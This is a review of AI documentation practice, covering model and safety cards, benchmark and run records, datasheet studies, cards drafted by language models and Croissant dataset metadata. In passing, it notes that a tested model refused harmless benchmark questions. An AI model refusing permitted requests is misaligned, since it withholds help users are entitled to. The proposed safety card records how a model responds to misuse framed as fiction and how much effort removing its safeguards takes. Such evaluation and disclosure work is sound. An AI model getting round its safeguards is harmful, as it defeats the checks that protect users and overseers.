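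Among the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, all but two had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Most (425) had an explicit license, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. About 61% used permissive open-source licenses, which let people use the model for almost anything and so conflict with a list of forbidden uses. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained, while the developer's identity mattered more. This does not contradict Liang and colleagues' finding that popular models had fuller cards, because all 500 models were popular.

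In the paper's proposed "safety card", developers first state which model theirs came from, which other models influenced it, and who or what graded its answers. They then describe how the model responded to specific kinds of misuse, such as a harmful request presented as fiction, and how much effort it took to remove its safeguards. Benchmark scores are optional. The card applies to only one release, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card.

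The counts of policies and licenses show that cards often come without enforceable rules, but the evidence about the cards' content is weaker. The word search included ordinary terms such as "capabilities", and a card that used this word counted as covering both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the two most common topics. The counts therefore probably overstate how often cards discuss these risks. Differences between developers may partly reflect the length of their cards. The paper also gives no count of the cards that fail to disclose the influence of other models, although this is central to its argument.

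The share of models with an acceptable use policy depends on which policies are counted. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers left it out because neither the cards nor the licenses mention it. Including it would raise the share from 21.2% to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring what a reader would learn from the card, but not for measuring how many developers have written any rules.

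There are also objections to the remedy, several of them raised in the paper. Required disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, and they cost money. The paper's response is that its intended readers are technically skilled. That is true of many developers, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and the proposed form has several pages of checkboxes. Developers would still be reporting on themselves, so the paper recommends outside audits. Licenses may be hard to enforce, partly because model weights may not qualify for copyright, and people who intend to misuse a model can ignore its card. Nobody has measured whether the three documents together would reduce misuse. The paper suggests comparing misuse rates between models with more and less complete documentation.

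## What benchmark documentation records about a score

A reader needs two records to interpret a benchmark score in a model card. The first describes the benchmark and can be reused for every model tested on it. It gives what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, the questions, the scoring rule, the known faults and the version. The second describes the run, which is the test of a particular model that produced the score, so each score needs its own. It gives the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings, any tools the model could use, the number of attempts, and who did the testing.

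*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains most of both records for a benchmark that Google researchers released in November. The benchmark consists of short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The table shows the main entries for one of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Record | Fact | Entry |
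|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Purpose | To find out how consistently models answer easy questions correctly |
| Benchmark | Items | 544 questions in 136 families of four similar questions; 58% include an image |
| Benchmark | Scoring | Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares each answer with a reference |
| Benchmark | Known faults | The makers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed; most images are AI-generated |
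| Benchmark | Version | November 2026; 112 questions public, 432 private |
| Run | Model | GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning effort |
| Run | Prompt | The question alone, with no system prompt |
| Run | Sampling settings | OpenAI's defaults |
| Run | Tools | None |
| Run | Attempts | Six per question |
| Run | Tester | Researchers at Google, a competitor of OpenAI |

Reasoning effort controls how much a model works on a question before it answers. On the benchmark's strictest measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% at the highest effort and 74.3% at the lowest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranged from 35.3% to 67.6%. A score reported without the effort setting could therefore be off by 18 or even 32 points for someone who uses a different setting.

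Even the model's name may not show which model produced a score. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash before the tests and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so anyone who tried to test the old model would have received answers from the new one. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results.

People outside Google can re-run only part of the benchmark, because 432 of the questions are private. Keeping them private helps keep them out of training data, where models could learn the answers. Models rank in almost the same order on the public questions as on the full set (rank correlation 0.97), so outsiders can check the ranking but not the exact scores.

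### How the scoring rule changes the claim

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five of its six attempts. Its score for a single try is 5/6, or 83%. If the scoring rule allows four tries and requires only one success, the score is 100%, because any four of the six attempts include a correct one. If all four tries must be correct, the score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the mistake.

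Kelly and colleagues score a family of four questions by multiplying the four all-correct scores together. The product estimates the chance that a model gets 16 tries right, four on each question. If the model in the example answered the other three questions correctly every time, the family would score only 33%, although the model got 23 of 24 answers right.

| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
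|---|---|---|
| One try is correct | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| At least one of four tries at a question is correct | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| All four tries at a question are correct | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| At least one of 16 tries across a family is correct | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| All 16 tries across a family are correct | 92.4% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right. Some widening of the gap is inevitable, because one mistake fails the whole set of 16.

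The right rule depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can run several suggested solutions and keep one that works may need only one success. A hospital that applies a model to every arriving patient needs it to be right each time, including on patients who differ only slightly.

An overseer can also use the scores to judge whether asking a model the same question again would help expose mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for one question are almost the same under all three rules because it usually got a question right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, so repeating a question would seldom expose its mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 varied more between attempts, so a second answer would more often reveal an error.

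Kelly and colleagues counted the model's refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Counting every response without an answer as correct would raise the model's strictest score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the testers made to tell how often the model gives a wrong answer.

### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

Both records can be complete even when the benchmark tests something other than what its name suggests. Researchers call how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. For instance, an arithmetic test made up of long word problems also tests reading.

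Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in what the benchmarks were meant to measure, their tasks and their scoring that weakened the conclusions people could draw from the results. A benchmark record can expose such problems if it defines the ability being tested and explains why the tasks represent it.

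Kelly and colleagues checked that their questions were easy and fair. They wrote an original question and several variants for each of 315 families, and four people independently tried each original. They dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. A quality audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families (46%) for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. Other benchmarks may contain many faulty questions if their makers did not check as carefully.

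Scoring can also fail, because a correct answer can take many forms and another language model usually does the grading. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them might have been acceptable. That rate is too low to change the main results, although it is also a model's estimate.

The benchmark still supports a narrower claim than its name might suggest. Because the makers kept questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, the scores do not measure how often a model fails on everyday requests. They also do not show that models are less consistent than people. Individual people answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on 16 tries. If a person with that accuracy made mistakes independently, the chance of getting 16 answers right in a row would be about 21% (0.908¹⁶).

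The overall score also combines very different abilities. Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. By the strictest rule, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions but 69.9% on visual ones. A hospital that wants a model to read typed nurses' notes would learn more from the text-only results, where the nine highest-ranked models scored between 83% and 97%.

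### Formats for recording benchmarks and evaluations

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard way to describe a benchmark, and *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assesses existing benchmarks and proposes best practices for making them. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for describing evaluations in AI companies' model reports. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests.

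*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the method of an evaluation. Its form has 27 questions, some mandatory, in five parts: who made the evaluation and when, what it evaluates, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. The part on method covers who or what judges the answers, because experts, crowd workers, computer programs and other language models can make different mistakes.

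The form also covers the purpose of an evaluation. Developers who are improving a model need quick results that show what went wrong, while operators and regulators need to know about rare but serious failures. A test designed for developers may therefore be of little use to a regulator. Bordes and colleagues at Meta filled in the form for three well-known benchmarks: ImageNet for recognizing images, HumanEval for programming, and MT-Bench, in which a language model judges conversations. These examples show that the questions fit different kinds of tests, but they don't show whether the form helps readers interpret scores.

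The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance for people who run benchmarks on language models, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary. They cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The main audience is technical staff, though NIST also sought comments from people who buy AI systems.

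NIST released the initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still linked to the draft in its guidance on automated evaluations. That guidance excludes the interpretation of results, where a nontechnical overseer is most likely to need help.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers NIST to its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study of agent reliability by Rabanser and others, which found that agents' consistency had improved more slowly than their accuracy on various benchmarks. Reports on agents therefore need results from repeated runs as well as an average.

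### Tracing GPT-5's score on MATH

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark and run records on a public website. Its format draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and on interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The site takes its benchmark descriptions from cards that a language model drafted from published sources. Its run data come from Every Eval Ever, a shared repository with a standard format for test results.

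A leaderboard typically lists a model, a benchmark and a score, such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". Reuel and colleagues trace this score through five levels:

1. The family is MATH, a group of related tests of mathematical problem-solving.
2. The composite is Artificial Analysis, which presents results from 15 benchmarks together.
3. The benchmark is MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.
4. The split, or part of the benchmark, is advanced mathematics.
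5. The metric is accuracy, the share of problems the model answered correctly.

A reader can now see that the score covers one part of one benchmark in the MATH family and came from Artificial Analysis. The levels also keep readers from confusing a score on one test with an average of several. For example, in one record from HELM, a suite of benchmarks run at Stanford University, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a score of 0.713 on a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro and a mean of 0.634 across the suite. The website files the first number with other testers' MMLU-Pro results and marks the second as a summary.

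The paper gives two scores from Artificial Analysis for GPT-5 on MATH-500, 99.4% and, elsewhere, 98.9%. A third organization's score falls between 98.9% and the 84.7% from a site called LLM Stats. Reuel and colleagues do not explain why Artificial Analysis has two scores. One pass through 500 problems can produce 98.8% or 99.0% but not 98.9%, so the 98.9% figure may be an average over several runs or settings. The path's five levels identify the test and the metric but not the run settings, which are in another part of the record if anyone entered them.

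### How many records include the run settings

Evaluation Cards attach four "signals" to the scores: reproducibility, completeness, provenance and comparability. Reuel and colleagues calculated them for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 4, 2026. The data included 101,955 results from 30 organizations, which they grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different totals for results and interviews.)

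For the reproducibility signal, software checks whether a record includes the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the token limit, which caps the length of its output. Records of agent tests must also include the name of the testing software, the plan for the evaluation and its limits. The check flags a result if any required entry is missing.

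It flagged 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Reuel and colleagues had reports from both the model's developer and an outside tester for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

These figures cover only what reached the database, which collects results through file converters, copies of leaderboards and volunteer contributions. Developers may have published settings that nobody added to it. The missing settings are still a problem for anyone who relies on the database, but they do not prove that 96.5% of results are impossible to re-run.

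The check is also only a rough guide to whether someone could repeat a test. A record can pass without including the prompt or the reasoning effort, even though changing the effort alone shifted GPT-6.2 Astra's score on *Humanity's First Exam* by 18 points. Kelly and colleagues, however, used each company's default temperature, so they may have had no number to enter. Another tester could still repeat that choice by leaving the setting alone, if the company had not changed the default.

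### Why the median benchmark record is so empty

The completeness signal is the average score across 28 fields, including the benchmark's goal, its limitations and how to interpret its results. Most fields score 1 if they have content and 0 if they do not. A field with several parts is scored by the fraction of parts filled in, so two out of four gives 0.5.

The median score for the 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, equivalent to three complete fields out of 28. This seems mainly to reflect the website's own coverage. Only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching card from the automatic system, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with cards scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark could be thoroughly documented in a paper and still score low because the system had not produced a card for it.

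High scores need similar caution, because the score does not measure whether the questions are good or the entries thorough. MMLU-Pro has 26 of the 28 fields. It lacks a link to a plan published before the test and a statement of whether the benchmark is still maintained, and no benchmark in the collection has either. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as evidence of a rigorous evaluation, so they do not award grades.

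### Who reported a score, and whether others agree

The provenance signal shows whether a score came from the model's developer, an outside party or a collaboration, and whether anyone else reported it. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark. Only one party reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Scores reported only by the model's developer were most common for agent (15.1%) and general (12.5%) benchmarks, and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

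When there is more than one score, software calculates the comparability signal by subtracting the lowest score from the highest and dividing by the range of the metric's scale. It flags results above 5%, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100. It compares scores from different set-ups used by the same tester, and separately compares scores from different testers.

In 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported a score on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the threshold. These groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the data, so the result does not mean that half of all benchmark scores are unreliable. Reuel and colleagues also report a much lower rate, 7.2%, across all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter.

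Some disagreements are too large to be due to chance. One display of MMLU-Pro results lists three scores for Alibaba's QwQ-32B: 76.4% from Artificial Analysis, 70.4% from the benchmark's own leaderboard, and 12.0% from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On the same display, 82 of 172 models have scores that differ by more than five points between sources. The paper's text counts only six such models for this benchmark, perhaps because it defines a reporter differently.

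Other differences may come from mismatched names. Testers write the names of models and benchmarks in many ways, and software has to match the names that refer to the same thing. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. It can report a false disagreement if it treats two benchmarks as one, or miss a real disagreement if it treats one benchmark as two.

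The five-point threshold is the same for tests of every size. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers is 6.7 points, which could easily be luck. Near the top of the scale, the threshold can miss important differences. It would not flag the gap between 98% and 94%, although the lower score means three times as many errors.

A better comparison would account for the uncertainty in each score. NIST AI 800-3 shows one way to estimate it, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method, a generalized linear mixed model, can separate variation between questions from other variation. In many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. Such methods require the results for individual questions, so a run record with only the final percentage is not enough.

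### Research and summary views

The website presents the same data in two views. The summary view, which readers see first, is for policy staff and other nontechnical readers. It describes in plain language what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The research view is for people who run evaluations. It lists each missing setting and the differences between set-ups that might explain conflicting scores.

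Simplifying the signals can introduce mistakes. When a run setting is missing, the summary view shows the warning "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." But the software checks the temperature and token limit, not the prompt. A tester who published the full prompt but left out the token limit would get the same warning, and an official reading it could ask the tester for the wrong information.

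All the policy staff interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details. Participants generally liked the website, and one said it would save a lot of time. However, Reuel and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, and most participants lived in North America. The researchers plan further user studies but have not yet tested whether either view helps people make better decisions about a model.

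## Writing documentation and keeping it accurate

The person who fills in a model card seldom knows everything that belongs in it. For the triage model, the facts might be spread across the vendor's staff like this:

| Fact | Who knows it | When to record it | Can software supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of the patients in the training data are children | Data engineer | While assembling the data | Yes, by counting |
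| Nurses skipped the pain score on busy nights | Staff who collected the records | During collection | Only the number of blanks |
| "Urgent" means a risk score of 0.3 or more | Data scientist | On setting the threshold | Yes, from the code |
| Why the threshold is 0.3 and not 0.2 | Data scientist and the doctors who advised | On setting the threshold | No |
| A clinic used an earlier version to send patients home | Customer support | When the report comes in | No |

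Winecoff and Bogen recommend recording the development process while it is going on. Nobody can tell from a finished model how people labeled its data or which reviews it went through. Someone who writes the documentation the day before release has to collect these details from colleagues, some of whom may have left.

### What practitioners wrote when asked

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022) describes a study that Heger, Marquis and colleagues ran in the summer of 2020. They asked 14 data scientists, engineers and other staff on four teams at one large technology company to each answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had worked with recently, and interviewed everyone before and after.

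Only one of the 11 datasheets analyzed was detailed throughout. Its author spent five to six hours on it, including one or two answering the questions and the rest noting where the company already kept each fact. Other participants took between 30 minutes and three hours. Gebru and colleagues had worded the questions to discourage one-word answers, but most participants answered the first part of each question and ignored the request for a description.

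The questions participants could answer depended on their job. Data scientists who worked with finished datasets often did not know how the data was collected, while engineers closer to the raw data struggled with questions about cleaning and labeling. Only one participant asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Others left blanks or wrote that they were unsure, so someone else at the company may have known the answers missing from these datasheets.

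Participants gave especially thin answers to the questions about harm. Five said there were no tasks their dataset should not be used for, and others listed only uses that company policy or regulations prohibited. One objected that they could not "predict the future". Participants mostly wanted to learn from documentation whether they were allowed to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether using it was a good idea.

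Ten of the 14 chose datasets that grow continuously, although datasheets were designed for fixed datasets. One of the ten did not know how to state the collection period, because the company had been collecting the data since its founding.

Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants every question at once in a 15-page Word document, with no guidance on when to answer each one, and the participants' managers had not asked for the work. The results show what people write when nobody requires documentation, and a vendor whose customers insist on answers may write better ones.

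### The writer pays and another team benefits

One participant told Heger and colleagues, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Suppose a good card takes its author five hours and saves ten later users two hours each. The company gains 15 hours overall, but the author loses five and may miss a deadline.

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard similar complaints in interviews with 24 practitioners, 12 from firms that sell AI platforms, eight from big technology corporations and four from consultancies. Someone leading documentation work at a large company said the people who write model cards get very little out of them. Engineers said documentation did not count toward promotion. The chief technology officer of a startup expected the board to prefer another data scientist to a risk manager.

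These interviews probably understate the problem. Chang and Custis recruited volunteers through experts and social media and accepted only people whose work already involved documentation, so the sample leaves out companies that write nothing down.

Good documentation can help other teams substantially. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, looked for information that could help software engineers specify what a larger system must do, such as the input a model accepts or the conditions in which it fails. They found it in 83% of the sentences in ten model cards and 88% of those in ten datasheets. They deliberately chose good examples, so typical documents would probably score lower. Even these examples were repetitive and mixed broad aims with small technical details.

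Writers sometimes benefit from their own documentation. One team in the study by Heger and colleagues started recording provenance after a dataset turned out to be useless because nobody had written down where it came from. Another participant hoped documentation would stop colleagues from interrupting, but said that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then ask for a meeting anyway.

The people who label data may have even less influence over what goes into a dataset's documentation. According to Heger and colleagues, Miceli and colleagues argued in a 2021 workplace study that documentation of computer vision datasets should expose the unequal power between the clients who commission a dataset and the people who label it. A datasheet written only by the client could present a disputed category, such as a person's race, as fact.

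Some employers have changed the incentives for writing documentation. Interviewees told Chang and Custis about companies that require it before a product launch, count it as part of a project's output, or assign it as a regular task. Other interviewees kept rough notes every day and tidied them at the end of each stage. On one team, business analysts wrote the requirements, developers implemented them and testers checked the results, so each group depended on the previous group's documents and noticed when they were poor.

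Nobody has tested whether these measures make documents more accurate. Winecoff and Bogen found that rushed practitioners sometimes copy text from documents about other systems. A launch review that checks only for empty fields would let such text through.

### DocML puts the questions next to the code

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to document their models while they program. It runs in JupyterLab, where people keep code and notes together in a notebook. A panel beside the notebook lists the sections of a model card, including ethical considerations, with a short explanation of each and links to good examples for some. DocML points out empty sections before the writer exports the card. It also links sections to the code they describe, which makes it easier to check one against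 the other.

The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to work with or without DocML, eight in each group. Both groups had learned about model cards beforehand. Participants spent about 20 minutes choosing a model and improving its incomplete card, then another 20 minutes building a new model and updating the card. The researchers had secretly made the original card contradict the notebook in three places.

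| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted errors fixed | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The difference on ethics is weaker than it looks. A technical fault kept one of the three people who wrote about ethics from using DocML until the end of the second task. Chance could also explain the result. If three of the 16 participants would have mentioned ethics with or without the tool, random assignment would put all three in the same group one time in five. The three wrote only briefly about ethics, mainly noting that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, though one also discussed its impact on two groups of people.

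DocML helped people keep their documents consistent. It stores the card's text in the notebook itself. Six of the eight people without it corrected the card but left the old text in the notebook, while six of the eight who used it avoided this problem. But DocML did not help them find the planted errors. The two groups together fixed only 19 of 48, even though they had the code in front of them. The participants had little time and were new to the tool, so the study cannot show how DocML would affect documentation over months of ordinary work.

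### What software can keep up to date

A document that was accurate at release can become wrong the next time the model changes. One practitioner told Chang and Custis about a model that had changed many times within a few months and whose owner then left the company. In the study by Heger and colleagues, one participant would have little confidence in a two-year-old datasheet, and several considered the code more reliable than any description of it.

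Software can take some facts directly from the data, the code and the training logs, including the number of records, the share of missing values, the training settings, the version number and the test scores. It can also detect problems that people overlook, such as the duplicate books in BookCorpus. Heger and colleagues suggest having software fill in simple entries like these and attach privacy and legal approvals.

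People have to record the reasons for design choices and any known misuse. The triage code contains the threshold of 0.3 but not the doctors' argument that a lower one would produce too many false alarms, and a training log cannot show that a clinic used the model to send patients home. Google's Model Card Toolkit can put a model's test results into a card, but Bhat and colleagues found only one suitable project on GitHub that used it. They suspect it offers little help with the sections developers find hard to write.

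Partial automation can also make a document look more current than it is. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the parts people must update by hand are often the most important for managing risk and the most likely to go out of date. If the vendor retrains the triage model in June, software can insert the new date and error rate above a risk section that nobody has reviewed since March. Giving each section its own date and named owner would let readers see which parts are out of date.

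Some documents mention future updates without guaranteeing them. One datasheet examined by Peng and colleagues states that no erratum exists yet but that the creators will make one "as necessary". The researchers counted this promise as irrelevant to engineers, who cannot build a system on corrections that may never appear.

### Cards written by language models

Language models can draft the descriptive parts of a card from papers and web pages. *MetaGAI*, published in April 2026, tests how well they do this for 2,541 models and datasets. Ten language models wrote cards, each from a research paper. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in 79% of the fields that had content in the reference model cards and 70% of those in the reference data cards. Average coverage across the ten models was above 70% for explicit facts such as model details and performance, but below 50% for subjects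 such as ethics and maintenance.

More complete model cards did not always get higher quality ratings. Google's Gemma-3-27B filled in 73% of the fields and received an average rating of 3.94 out of 5, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini filled in only 22% but received 4.28. Three other language models rated the cards for accuracy, support in the sources, relevance, consistency and usefulness.

Language models also wrote the reference cards. The Qwen model that later scored highest selected relevant passages from the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page, and this may have given it an advantage. Three other models wrote drafts, and a larger model checked the drafts against the sources and combined them. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the reference cards at about 4.1 out of 5 on average, so the cards are reasonable but imperfect references. The 79% measures how often the Qwen model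 covered the same fields as another machine-written card, not how much of its card was true.

The reason for the gaps is unclear. The two students' quality ratings barely changed when the Qwen model received the repository and the Hugging Face page as well as the paper. *MetaGAI* takes this as evidence that the model overlooks facts scattered across long documents. But the ratings did not measure how many fields were filled in, and elsewhere *MetaGAI* attributes the gaps to a lack of information in the sources.

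Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tackle missing information more directly in *AdaQE-CG*, a paper from the same month. Their system queries a paper repeatedly, rewording each query to look for what the last answer lacked. If a field is still empty, the system looks for up to ten similar cards and writes an entry based on theirs. It may borrow intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations, but never the developers' names or contact details.

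Borrowing limitations from other models' cards is risky for oversight. Suppose the triage card contains nothing about children because the vendor never tested the model on them. Cards for similar models might mention slightly lower accuracy for young patients, and the system could add the same caution to the triage card. A hospital that might have asked for a test if the card were blank on this point would instead read a plausible statement.

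Human and machine judges disagreed about the results. The table shows the average scores out of 5 given by two language models and two groups of master's students.

| Cards | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Data cards by AdaQE-CG | 4.47 and 4.48 | 3.34 and 2.74 |
| Data cards by people | 4.31 and 4.31 | 3.59 and 3.70 |
| Model cards by AdaQE-CG | 4.33 and 4.46 | 3.74 and 3.32 |
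| Model cards by people | 4.29 and 4.33 | 3.98 and 3.50 |

The language models preferred the generated cards on average, but both groups of students ranked the human cards first on every measure, including accuracy. The people who prepared the human cards had machine-written versions to consult. Only the language models' ratings support Zhang and colleagues' claim that their system is better than people at preparing data cards.

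Neither paper reports what share of the statements in its generated cards is false, which a hospital would need to know before relying on a card. *MetaGAI* tested models from 2025, and newer models can probably find more of the information in the sources. The paper recommends treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

### A common template or one that fits the case

A hospital comparing five triage models would want their model cards to have the same headings in the same order. Participants in the study by Heger and colleagues saw this advantage of a shared format, and one liked knowing exactly where to look in another team's datasheet. But participants also complained about questions that did not apply to them, such as those about distribution to outsiders, because most of their datasets would never leave the company.

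NIST has proposed a common standard for documenting datasets and models. In a pilot project that began in 2025, it writes early versions of standards, called "zero drafts", and passes them to standards organizations to develop further. That year it published an outline of the documentation draft and asked for comments. The outline was only a proposal, and the project aims to produce voluntary standards.

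Common fields can make documents more complete, as Rondina and colleagues found with licenses, but a template that suits everyone may be too general to be useful. For example, a question about accents matters for voice recordings but not for X-rays. Heger and colleagues suggest an interactive form in which earlier answers determine later questions. The creator of an internal dataset would skip the questions about outside distribution, and someone with a continuously growing dataset would get instructions for describing it.

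Writers who customize the form themselves may leave out important warnings. Nine of the 24 people Chang and Custis interviewed adapted public templates, such as model cards, to their own needs. One shortened a template because it had too many questions, some of them hard to answer. Several interviewees found questions about possible misuse particularly difficult, so teams that drop the hard questions could remove warnings an overseer needs. A standard could prevent this by making those questions compulsory and accepting "not known" as an answer.

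Answers under identical headings may not be comparable. Chang and Custis found that teams within one company could understand the same term differently, especially when one team built products and the other reviewed them. For example, two triage vendors could both report an "error rate" of 5%, even though one counts every wrong ranking and the other counts only urgent patients the model missed. A template therefore has to define the measure as well as leave space for the number.

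## Finding and reusing datasets and models

A data scientist who wants to predict bed shortages might start from another hospital's records of emergency visits. She has to find a dataset, judge whether it suits the task, check the license, load the files, and notice if the data later change. Software can help with each step if the dataset comes with machine-readable metadata, documentation in a fixed format that programs can search, check and load. The usual metadata format for machine-learning datasets is Croissant. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains it.

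### What a Croissant record contains

*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) describes a record with four layers. The table shows these layers for PASS, a collection of photographs without people and the main example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026).

| Layer | What it covers | Entries for PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | General facts | Name, description, web page, license, how to cite it |
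| Resources | The files and where to get them | A table of details about the images; an archive; the image files inside the archive |
| Structure | How the files fit together | One record per image, with the picture, an identifying code and the date taken |
| Semantics | What kind of thing each value is | An image, a piece of text, a date |

PASS stores its pictures and their dates in separate files. Each picture's file name contains its identifying code, and a table lists the same code beside the date. The Croissant record includes this link, so software can match every date to the right picture without a special program for PASS. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two popular toolkits for building models, can load Croissant datasets directly. Adding a record does not change the data files, so a platform can add records to datasets it already holds.

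A record can also mark which examples are for training and which are for testing. A program that needs only the validation images from COCO, a well-known image dataset, can then download just the file that contains them.

### Searching for a dataset

Croissant builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. Google Dataset Search can therefore find Croissant datasets across many platforms, and users can filter the results to show only those datasets. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata in February, while Akhtar and colleagues reported more than 400,000 in 2024. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate the metadata automatically.

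Hospital records are harder to find this way, so the data scientist's search may miss the dataset most like her own hospital's. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues point out that creating a Croissant file usually starts with uploading the data to a public platform, which is not an option for data under access controls. Croissant Baker can create the file from a folder on the data owner's computer, but NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, still listed it as an early test version in its 2026 guidelines.

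### Judging whether the data fit

To judge fit, she needs the kind of information that a datasheet contains. A Croissant extension for responsible AI has fields for it, based on earlier formats such as datasheets and data cards. NeurIPS recommended Croissant files for its datasets track in 2024 and made them mandatory in 2025. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, then announced that dataset submissions must also include a minimum set of responsible-AI fields. Here are the eight fields with invented entries for the triage data:

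| Required field | Entry for the triage data |
|---|---|
| Limitations | One hospital; 4% of patients are children |
| Biases | Notes may be shorter for patients who needed an interpreter |
| Personal or sensitive information | Age, language, health |
| Use cases | Checked for ranking adults by urgency; not checked for predicting bed shortages |
| Social impact | Could speed up urgent care; could delay care for groups with little data |
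| Synthetic data | None |
| Source datasets | The hospital's visit records |
| Collection, cleaning and labeling | Nurses entered the notes on arrival; staff removed names |

The data scientist would learn from the entry on use cases that nobody has tested the data for her purpose. NeurIPS asks creators for evidence that the data measure what they are supposed to measure, and for a list of uses for which the creators have not established this.

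Authors who leave out these fields risk rejection. An online validator checks whether the file is valid and sufficiently complete, and whether software can load the data. It cannot verify that entries are true, so if a creator wrongly reported no known biases, a reviewer would have to catch the error.

The 700,000 existing records probably contain much less information about whether a dataset suits a particular use. According to NeurIPS, the main hosting platforms fill in only Croissant's core fields, and creators have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves. A dataset can therefore be easy to find and load even though its record contains no warnings.

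People also find responsible-AI fields harder to fill in consistently than core fields. Akhtar and colleagues asked nine volunteers to describe ten popular datasets, with three people describing each one, and measured how closely their answers matched on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The average was 0.55 for core fields, 0.41 for responsible-AI fields, and 0.29 for the demographics of the people who labeled the data. Low scores do not prove that the volunteers disagreed, because two people can express the same fact in different words. But some volunteers reported that information was missing or hard to extract from the existing documentation. All nine came from the Croissant development community, so outsiders might find the task harder.

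### Checking the license

Croissant requires a license for every dataset. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, can also express detailed conditions in code, such as "non-commercial research only", so that software can check whether a proposed use is allowed. The check works only if the code is correct. In one of the specification's examples, the text describes permission for general research, but the code permits health or medical use. Software that applied this code could reject research that the text allows.

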